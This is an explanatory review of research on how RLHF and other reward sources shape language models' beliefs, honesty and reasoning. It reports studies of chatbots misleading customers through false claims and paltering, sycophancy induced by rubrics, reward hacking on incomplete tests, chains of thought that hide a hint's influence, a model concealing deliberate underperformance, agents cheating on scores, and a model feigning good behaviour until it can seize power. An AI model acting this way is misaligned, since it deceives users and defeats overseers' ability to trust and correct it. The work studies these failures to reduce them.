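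A truth probe uses a model's internal activity rather than its answers. Researchers record this activity on statements known to be true or false, fit a simple classifier that separates the two, and apply it to new statements. The classifier may have picked up something related to truth, such as how often people make a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent, consistent across topics, and used by the model in producing its behaviour. A probe that only predicts truth well meets the first condition but may fail the last.

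### Belief before and after post-training

A model's internal representation of truth seems to survive post-training almost unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They calculated a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe built from the base Llama classified statements in the instruction-tuned version about as accurately as that version's own probe, differing by less than four percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model's activity also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding its own direction.

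Post-training changed how Llama handles harmful requests much more than how it marks statements as true. Removing the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from it left them at 95%.

This does not show that every belief survived post-training. A network can keep the same direction for truth and still move a particular statement from the false end to the true end. Du and colleagues also tested simple statements, such as those about which country a city is in, and there was little reason to expect post-training to change these.

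Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to shift the probe scores of particular statements by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected statements that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They scored these on a scale where 0 is the average probe score of false statements and 1 is the average of true ones. They also presented each false claim as the model's own statement, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they tested a version of the model with emergent misalignment on false statements about other subjects, including historical atrocities.

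| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training that includes DPO | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained by imitation adopted the character convincingly, giving Darwin's name or birthplace when asked, but its representation of the facts hardly changed. Character training made the model defend false claims more than four times as often, but on the probe those claims moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. Defending a claim is therefore weak evidence that a model represents it as true.

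Character training is the closest of the three to RLHF, because its DPO stage trained the model to favour in-character answers over its ordinary ones. But another language model wrote the preferred answers, and a further stage of imitation training followed, so the result can't be attributed to preference training alone. The shift for emergent misalignment is for statements about historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two rows.

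Imitation can affect a model's beliefs when the examples are personal. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, then gave them a questionnaire, both with no role and as a standard assistant. The trained belief persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. Some behaviour changed too, such as how readily a model stopped after being told that its answer was wrong. But a questionnaire measures belief by what the model says, so this result and the probe results may concern different things.

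Preference training can also change how a model internally represents its own progress. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a network's activity that tracks whether the model is doing well in a task. In one experiment, 50 models were each trained with DPO to pick one favoured word from a list. The favoured word's value on this axis rose, although the training loss did not measure it, and the rise carried over to ordinary sentences. The models also seemed more confident after choosing the word. The experiment suggests one way in which rewarding an answer could raise a model's confidence without giving it new evidence, although preferring a word is very different from believing a statement.

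### When claims come apart from beliefs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into a measurement. They estimate the model's belief p, from 0 to 1, by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the answer. They then record its claim to the user, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

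1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a chatbot's belief that a product has some feature is 0.9 for half of its products and 0.1 for the other half.

| Chatbot | Claims the feature when p = 0.9 | Claims the feature when p = 0.1 | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sincere | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Eager to sell | 100% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
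| Consistent liar | 0% | 100% | −1 | 0 |

The liar scores 0 because its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, so a low index is a good sign only if the correlation between the two is positive.

*Machine Bullshit* applied this to the shopping chatbots from the earlier experiment on feedback before and after a purchase. The researchers varied the information the chatbot had about the feature a customer wanted and recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had that feature. The figures are for Llama 3 8B.

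| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers had not worsened in the same way, so the researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

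The chatbots also misled customers without saying anything false. One way was paltering, or choosing true statements that give a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF and harmed customers more. With other techniques held fixed, it lowered the customer's outcome by 0.89 after RLHF, compared with 0.49 before, on the same scale from −1 to 1. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false claims about features, because a language model identified the paltering and people given the same task agreed poorly with one another.

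How far this applies to commercial assistants depends on how they are trained. Here, all the feedback came from simulated customers, the only aim was to satisfy them immediately, and nothing rewarded truth separately. Liang and colleagues found the same rise in satisfaction and fall in real benefit when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and advise on online courses, so the effect is not limited to shopping. But a developer who tells raters to check facts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, creates a different incentive.

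The paper's figures for commercial models are much less useful. It gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.952, close to total indifference, but the reported correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52. All six pairs of figures in that comparison fit if the correlations are ten times too large, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely explanation. Even with that corrected, a high index was likely from the start, because these tests included only cases where the truth was unfavourable, and beliefs that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

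Raters in the Arena data preferred more accurate answers, especially when the difference in accuracy was large, so truth affects the reward wherever raters can detect it. The shopping chatbots are an example of what happens where they can't. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore overstates its case when it argues that indifference to truth is built into RLHF because human preference rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and truth "carries no gradient".

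The gap between p and y also has other possible explanations. Both are model outputs, one in a quiz and one in a sales conversation. A text predictor could produce the right answer in the quiz and a salesman's answer in the sales conversation because each is likely in its setting. Applying a truth probe for the product's features during the sales conversation would give better evidence of whether the model represents the truth while its output contradicts it.

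### Informing and pleasing

People also say things that aren't quite true, often out of kindness. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech from psychology to estimate how language models weigh honesty against kindness. In the test, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars. The language model chooses what to tell the friend from eight descriptions, such as "terrible", "not amazing" and "amazing".

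The psychological model scores each description by how well the friend could infer the true rating from it, how high a rating the friend would infer, and how clearly it shows the balance between informing and pleasing that the speaker wants to appear to strike. The speaker is more likely to choose a description with a higher weighted total. Here is a simplified example for a one-star cake, with invented probabilities and without the third score. The informing score is the logarithm of the probability that the friend infers one star, and the pleasing score is the average number of stars the friend infers.

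| Description | Chance the friend infers one star | Average stars inferred | Total if informing has weight 0.8 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.3 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | 1.98 |

As a speaker gives less weight to informing the listener, the best choice shifts from a blunt truth to a tactful hint and then to a lie. Murthy and colleagues infer the weights that would best explain a model's choices.

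To see how preference training changes the weight a model gives to informing and to pleasing, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of comparisons, using both DPO and PPO. Training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on pleasing than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that covers a wider range of instructions. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the comparisons or the training method, and Qwen put more weight on informing throughout. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so their earlier post-training may account for part of that difference.

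Among commercial models, those that reason before answering appeared to give more weight to being seen as informative. This comparison is shaky because the versions with and without reasoning were often different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o. Murthy and colleagues found no strong sign of sycophancy in any model they tested. But choosing among eight phrases about a cake is a narrow test, and the fitted weights summarise behaviour without showing that the network calculates anything like them.

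### Proposing an answer and judging its effect

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, applies the same tradition in psychology to RLHF itself. A speaker with limited time can't consider every possible sentence. Such a speaker thinks of a few plausible ones, imagines how a listener would take each, and picks one that should have the intended effect:

probability of an utterance ∝ probability of proposing it × probability that the listener infers what was intended

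In RLHF, the starting policy proposes answers and the reward model stands in for the listener. If the second factor is e^(reward/β), the formula becomes the KL-penalised optimum given earlier. Nguyen compares this combination to slow, deliberate thinking. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce much the same answers directly, as someone who has often practised a conversation finds the right words at once.

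The account helps to locate failures. A model may answer badly because it never proposes a good answer, because its imagined listener is wrong, or because training hasn't matched the combination of the two. When the model chooses the flattering answer to the faulty calculation, its imagined listener is wrong. Having a person rank several of the model's answers can test this. If the person's favourites are much better than the model's, the model can propose good answers but judges them badly.

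Nguyen considers the reward model a poor listener in two respects. A score of 6 out of 10 for a summary doesn't show whether the summary was too long or inaccurate. The reward also predicts an immediate judgement rather than what happens when someone acts on the answer. This was the weakness in the shopping experiments.

The comparison with human thought needs some caution, because the equation holds for any reward with a KL penalty, even one from a program that checks sums, where there is no listener. The equation also describes only the goal of training, so it can't establish whether the finished model imagines a listener as it writes or has only learned the habits of a speaker who does.

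### From predicting to acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF made models worse at predicting what other people write, as might be expected if it turned a predictor into a speaker with purposes. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo had higher perplexity than their base models on web pages, news, scientific papers and even conversations with assistants. Further training on each kind of text did not close the gap, so a change in style alone does not explain it.

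The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models. Their answers to the same prompt also followed similar outlines. In each set of 100 answers, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 on average. Answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript repeated several long passages word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between.

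Li and colleagues suggest that these passages act as a blueprint. A long, coherent answer is easier to write when its later parts are predictable, so a model that acts benefits from making its own later text predictable. A model that predicts must instead account for everything a stranger might write next. They think some trade-off between acting and predicting may be unavoidable.

The loss of predictive ability is well supported for these models, though the comparison covers all of their post-training, not only RLHF. The evidence for planning is weaker. The KL-penalised optimum concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, which would make stock phrases recur even if the model planned nothing. Li and colleagues also found that a simple probe could predict upcoming tokens more accurately from the RLHF model's activity than from the base model's, but only up to three tokens ahead, which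 doesn't show that the model outlines a whole essay.

### Whether the written reasoning shows what drove the answer

How far a developer can rely on a chain of thought to show a model's reasoning depends on whether it is faithful and monitorable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it predicts the model's answers to related questions, and monitorable if it reveals when something the experimenters added has influenced the answer. A chain of thought that is easy to read may still lack either property.

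The usual test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint, and mentioned some kinds only 25% of the time. Models that write long reasoning may still do better than those that don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only hints about what the user believed.

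A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it tells the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* used a keyword analysis and found that 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Counting keywords is crude, since a model can repeat a hint without admitting that it had any influence. Still, the gap is more consistent with a model that leaves things out of its answers than with one that is unaware of them.

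Models sometimes write out reasoning they don't need to reach their answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before another model could do so from the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions it saved only 30%, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer. The text changed course, as in "wait, that's wrong", almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that these reversals reflected real changes in the model's belief.

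This pattern agrees with work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A developer can therefore trust a chain of thought more for a hard calculation than for an explanation of why the model complimented someone's poem, since it could have given the compliment without reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee more honest speech. In *Machine Bullshit*, GPT-4o-mini produced more empty rhetoric and paltering when told to reason before advising users.

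### When reward falls on the reasoning

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a good answer, whether or not that reasoning produced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise reward while the written reasoning reveals little about the shortcuts that earned it. The paper changes training so that the information needed for the answer has to pass through the written reasoning, which made the shortcuts easier to see.

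Rewarding faithfulness directly creates another score for the model to exploit. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used DPO to raise several faithfulness scores in Qwen2.5 7B, then examined the examples that had improved most. In some, the reasoning had become more consistent with the answer. In others, it was just shorter, or the model had written a justification for an answer it had already settled on. Such justifications can score well when the score rewards agreement between reasoning and answer, because it doesn't measure whether the reasoning led to the answer.

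The most common pressure on a model's reasoning is probably to make it shorter, since long chains of thought are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested several ways of training models to reason more briefly. Most lowered faithfulness, mainly because the models' final answers became less consistent rather than because the reasoning lost information. Some methods shortened the reasoning by 40% to 65% without lowering faithfulness. Monitorability mostly did not fall, and where it did, the drop depended on how much the training had shortened the reasoning.

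Most of these experiments use questions with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about reward models trained on human preferences. A rater who reads the reasoning also adds another incentive. If raters mark down reasoning that admits to following a hint, the model can score better by ignoring the hint or by following it without saying so. Hiding the hint's influence may be easier to learn, and the rater can't tell which the model has done.

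### What the thinker picture adds

Treating the model as a thinker leads to predictions that the other pictures don't require. If a model has a belief, changing it should affect what the model says, infers and does in any role. A character's opinions, by contrast, can be limited to that role, as they largely were when Llama imitated Darwin. If a model reasons its way to an answer, changing a step should change the conclusion in a way that makes sense. A reward-seeking model should instead change its conclusion when its beliefs about the grader change, even if every other reason stays the same.

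The picture also helps in choosing a remedy. More training on facts might help if RLHF had damaged the shopping chatbot's knowledge, but not if the chatbot still has the knowledge and is misreporting it, because the false claim would still earn more reward. Du and colleagues' results and the chatbot's multiple-choice answers make misreporting the more likely fault, at least for facts as simple as a television's resolution.

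Describing the model as a thinker is misleading when it suggests that there is one thinker with one set of beliefs, which a sincere answer or a chain of thought would reveal. The same network can affirm a claim in a sales conversation and deny it in a quiz, while a probe gives a score somewhere in between, and no rule determines which of these is the real belief. The description also encourages people to call any mismatch a lie, even though lying requires an intention to deceive. A chatbot that learned by trial and error that "yes" satisfies customers could produce the same mismatch without that intention.

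## Changing the source of the reward

Raters miss mistakes, sometimes enjoy flattery and often disagree, so developers have tried other sources of reward. These include AI judges that apply written principles, programs that check answers, raters with AI help, and a separate score for honesty. With all of these, training still moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so it matters what each source rewards and where that differs from the intended goal.

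### Judges that apply written principles

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. A second AI then replaces human raters in ranking pairs of answers, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies as the core technical difference from RLHF. People still write the principles, but the model is optimised for how the second AI applies them.

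An AI judge can compare far more answers than people can, and a developer can change a principle without collecting new human judgements. The principles have also grown more detailed, from a short list in the first version to about 80 pages in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which includes a warning that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. For *Thomson* (2026), developers worked with experts to collect contested issues from over 100 countries, then generated policies for handling them and used the policies as a training reward.

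Changing the principles in a constitution may have little effect on a model's benchmark scores. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution built from people's stated reasons and values with one inferred from preference data. Survey respondents strongly preferred the first constitution. Models trained on the two had similar benchmark scores, although the one trained on the first put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a flawed reward later in training could still teach a model what its constitution forbade.

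Principles also leave the judge to decide how much weight to give each consideration. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) made these weights explicit by turning Claude's constitution into 329 separately graded behaviours, of which they used 89. The reward is a weighted sum of the grades. To set the weights, the researchers had each of three open models rank answers under the constitution's guidance, then fitted weights that predicted the rankings.

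Here is a small invented example, in which a user asks about a faulty calculation:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Sycophancy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Flattery | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20 |

The weights are 1 for accuracy, 0.6 for warmth and +0.3 for sycophancy, so the flattering reply scores higher than the correction. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.3 lowers the flattering reply's total to 0.6 and leaves the correction at 1.12. A standard reward model could contain the same mistake without having a single number a developer could find and change.

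Something like this happened with Gemma 3 12B, whose weight on sycophancy was positive even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. When Gaebler and colleagues penalised sycophancy, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The grader detected sycophancy by comparing each answer with answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. This is more reliable than looking for agreement in a single answer, as the agreement penalty did.

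The rubric also limited what the reward could learn from biased labels. One item measured whether a model treated people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while the rubric-based ones mostly did not.

These experiments trained the models to imitate the best-graded answers from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would be more likely to find flaws in the grading. The rubric also doesn't control behaviours it leaves out, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimisation pressure could shift towards them.

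### When a rubric rewards kindness

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a slight overall preference for agreement in human comparisons, also tested whether AI-written rubrics make a model more sycophantic. They built a test of 3,298 messages from 953 invented users. Each message made a claim that was labelled as, for example, false or contested, so that the grader could count only inappropriate agreement. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

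The researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that prioritised it and another that prioritised its opposite. The request for the rubrics did not mention sycophancy. The researchers then used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric, and one more against a neutral judge.

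| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Prioritises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Prioritises its opposite | 36.9% |

The rubric for the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite in all 20 pairs. Optimisation widened the average gap from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. Compared with the neutral judge, the rubrics for the values increased inappropriate agreement by only two points. The rest of the final gap, about a third, came from the opposite rubrics making the model less sycophantic.

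The wording of the rubrics explains much of the effect, because a judge that followed two of them perfectly would reward sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric, which had the largest gap at almost six points, penalised answers that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

A rubric for kindness does not always have this effect. The model trained for mentorship showed slightly less inappropriate agreement than the neutral one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The main experiment shows how a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. A developer who wants a supportive assistant could state in the rubric that support does not include endorsing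 mistakes.

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when an assistant receives information about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models, including several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

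The effect was weaker when the profile was further from the message. With a long conversation about science and mathematics between them, the increase was 2.42 points. Long conversations that revealed a user's character also raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different user.

The profile's effect was more than twice the gap between opposite rubrics, but the two experiments used different models, so their results can't be compared directly. The users were also synthetic, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown. Still, a developer who never tests an assistant with a profile may underestimate how sycophantic it is toward users whose details it remembers.

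### Answers that a program can check

When answers are checked automatically, training optimises the policy to pass the check. If the check is accurate, a convincing but wrong answer gets no reward. Consistent with this, rewarding true correctness made models more accurate in a control experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Checks are usually incomplete, however. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 10% of attempts, and in 1% it uses a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the proper solution 79% of the time and the trick 8%. On a harder problem that the model never solves properly, the trick's share of attempts rises from 1% to 36%. An incomplete check therefore does the most harm on problems the model can't solve. The studies of reward hacking found that learning such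 tricks can sometimes lead to other bad behaviour.

A check also ignores whatever it doesn't measure, so a program that compares only the final number in a calculation gives the same reward to a clear explanation and to one with an invented step. Many requests also have no correct answer to compare with. Lambert says developers turn to preferences in such cases, for example to decide which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Checked rewards can therefore replace human approval for part of an assistant's work, but some other judge must still settle the conflict between kindness and honesty.

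### Raters with help

Developers can also keep human raters and help them notice more. An AI critic might point out a bug in a program or find the passage that contradicts a summary. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. In both cases, training optimises the policy for the approval raters give after receiving help, which should be closer to the intended goal than unaided approval if the help is good.

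The earlier example of convincing answers shows what the help must achieve. Half of the model's answers start out right, and β is 0.5.

| | Right answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 20% | 61% |
| Critic that exposes real faults | 40% | 5% | 73% |
| Critic that casts doubt on everything | 10% | 5% | 55% |

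Both critics reduce raters' approval of wrong answers by the same amount, but the second also reduces their approval of right answers, which makes training work less well than it would with no critic. A developer who rewarded critics only for catching mistakes would not notice this difference.

The repaired reading experiment indirectly supports helping raters, because accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model had the full story. But an AI supplied the reward, and several things changed at once. A direct test would train one model with assisted raters and another with unassisted raters, then compare their accuracy. Even when debaters help a rater, they can all miss the same error, and the rater may still choose the more eloquent debater.

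### A separate reward for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report for accuracy and completeness. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can earn reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

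The model might deceive the second judge as well, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing is usually easier than lying. Suppose a proper solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so hacking earns more. In the confession, denying the hack might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can prove the hack by pointing to the line of code responsible, so the judge might accept an honest confession 90% of the time. Even if the judge is easy to fool, honesty earns more whenever the judge accepts it more often than a lie.

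An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, so the judge caught fewer failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across several tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all answers. How honest the model was depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would have failed to admit about 9% of its faults if it misbehaved in half of its answers, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

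Later results were mostly better. Training generally made the model clearer about its faults, but the trained model seemed to do worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. This omission matters because an honest mistake and deliberate underperformance call for different responses.

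A critic points out in the LessWrong comment *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* that checking a model's report that everything is fine can be as hard as checking the original answer. When it is, the argument that honesty is easier no longer holds. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the report's questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions also don't prevent the bad behaviour they report, so the policy can keep learning to cheat in its answers.

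### Failures that researchers can measure

AI systems can also choose the training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking, in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes with each one, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

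Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 27%. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, and barred agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

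For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods outperformed the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. However, the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while an agent's best score came from about 150 attempts.

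The agents reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Nearly all their methods for reducing it trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two runs of the full system, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks, which were new tests of the same failure. This is little evidence about failures that nobody has measured, because an agent then has no score to improve. Even for known failures, results from working with only one benchmark did not generalise. Fixing one failure can also worsen another, and developers would not notice if the second had no test. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations.

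Their most realistic experiment has the same limit, because its audit covered only the ten failures that the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was trying to fix. The agent chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on the audit. That is impressive for so little data, given that the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. Errors could be much harder to notice in research without a clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such work could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor AI systems spot, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

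### How each method shapes the Assistant

According to the persona selection model, changing the source of the reward also changes how training selects the Assistant's character. In ordinary RLHF, the character emerges from raters' many separate judgements of individual answers, and usually nobody asks them which answer a wise and honest character would give. An agreeable answer can win each comparison even if the raters would prefer an assistant that tells them hard truths over the years. Raters with different tastes may also favour different characters, which could make the Assistant's behaviour less consistent across situations.

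A constitution describes the intended character directly, so developers can compare the model's behaviour with it. Other parts of training will determine whatever the description leaves out. A list of prohibited acts, for example, does not explain how the Assistant should handle uncertainty or treat a difficult user. This is a reason to write a long description of character instead of a short set of rules.

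Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its reasoning models, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason through them before answering. This narrower approach shapes how the Assistant thinks about safety but leaves most of its personality to other training. The written reasoning might express values the Assistant holds, or it might be a learned procedure for finding the relevant rule. The difference would show mainly in cases that no policy covers.

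These predictions come from a theory, and they are hard to test because developers often combine all three methods. They also depend on how much of the model's behaviour comes from the Assistant. If the underlying network has aims of its own, a better reward or a fuller constitution may only improve how well it plays the Assistant.

### A component or a complete solution

People arguing about whether RLHF can make AI safe often use the term for two different proposals, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes. In the narrow proposal, developers build a very powerful AI using feedback from unaided people. In the broad one, RLHF means any training on an overseer's evaluations and is one component of a larger plan. The overseer could use AI critics, and a separate team could search for inputs on which the model behaves badly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that the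 researcher known as davidad similarly distinguishes a "vanilla" plan from a broader one.

Shlegeris thinks the narrow proposal would probably go badly, for two reasons. First, the people overseeing the model may not know whether an answer is good, or may be wrong about it, in which case their feedback rewards deception. Second, a model could behave perfectly throughout training while waiting for a chance to seize power. Few alignment researchers defend the narrow proposal, so showing that it fails does not settle whether the broad one can work.

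Shlegeris expects the best plans to include RLHF in the broad sense. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defends the early research on related grounds, arguing that it is hard to work productively on more difficult alignment problems before putting basic solutions into practice.

Others object even to the broad proposal, because training a model to look good to an overseer also makes its remaining faults harder to see. Shlegeris shares this concern but knows of no competitive alternative. One critic suggested having AI systems pursue precisely specified goals inside a simulation. People would inspect the results and revise the goals, so the policy would never train directly on their approval. Another reader replied that nobody knows how to specify such goals for most of what people care about, and that choosing goals by their results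 would still push the system to look good, though less strongly.

The new sources of reward mostly improve oversight. Critics help people notice mistakes, checks catch some that people would miss, and confessions can reveal deliberate cheating. The problem of a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to misbehave can arise with any reward that depends only on what the model does in training, not just with human feedback.
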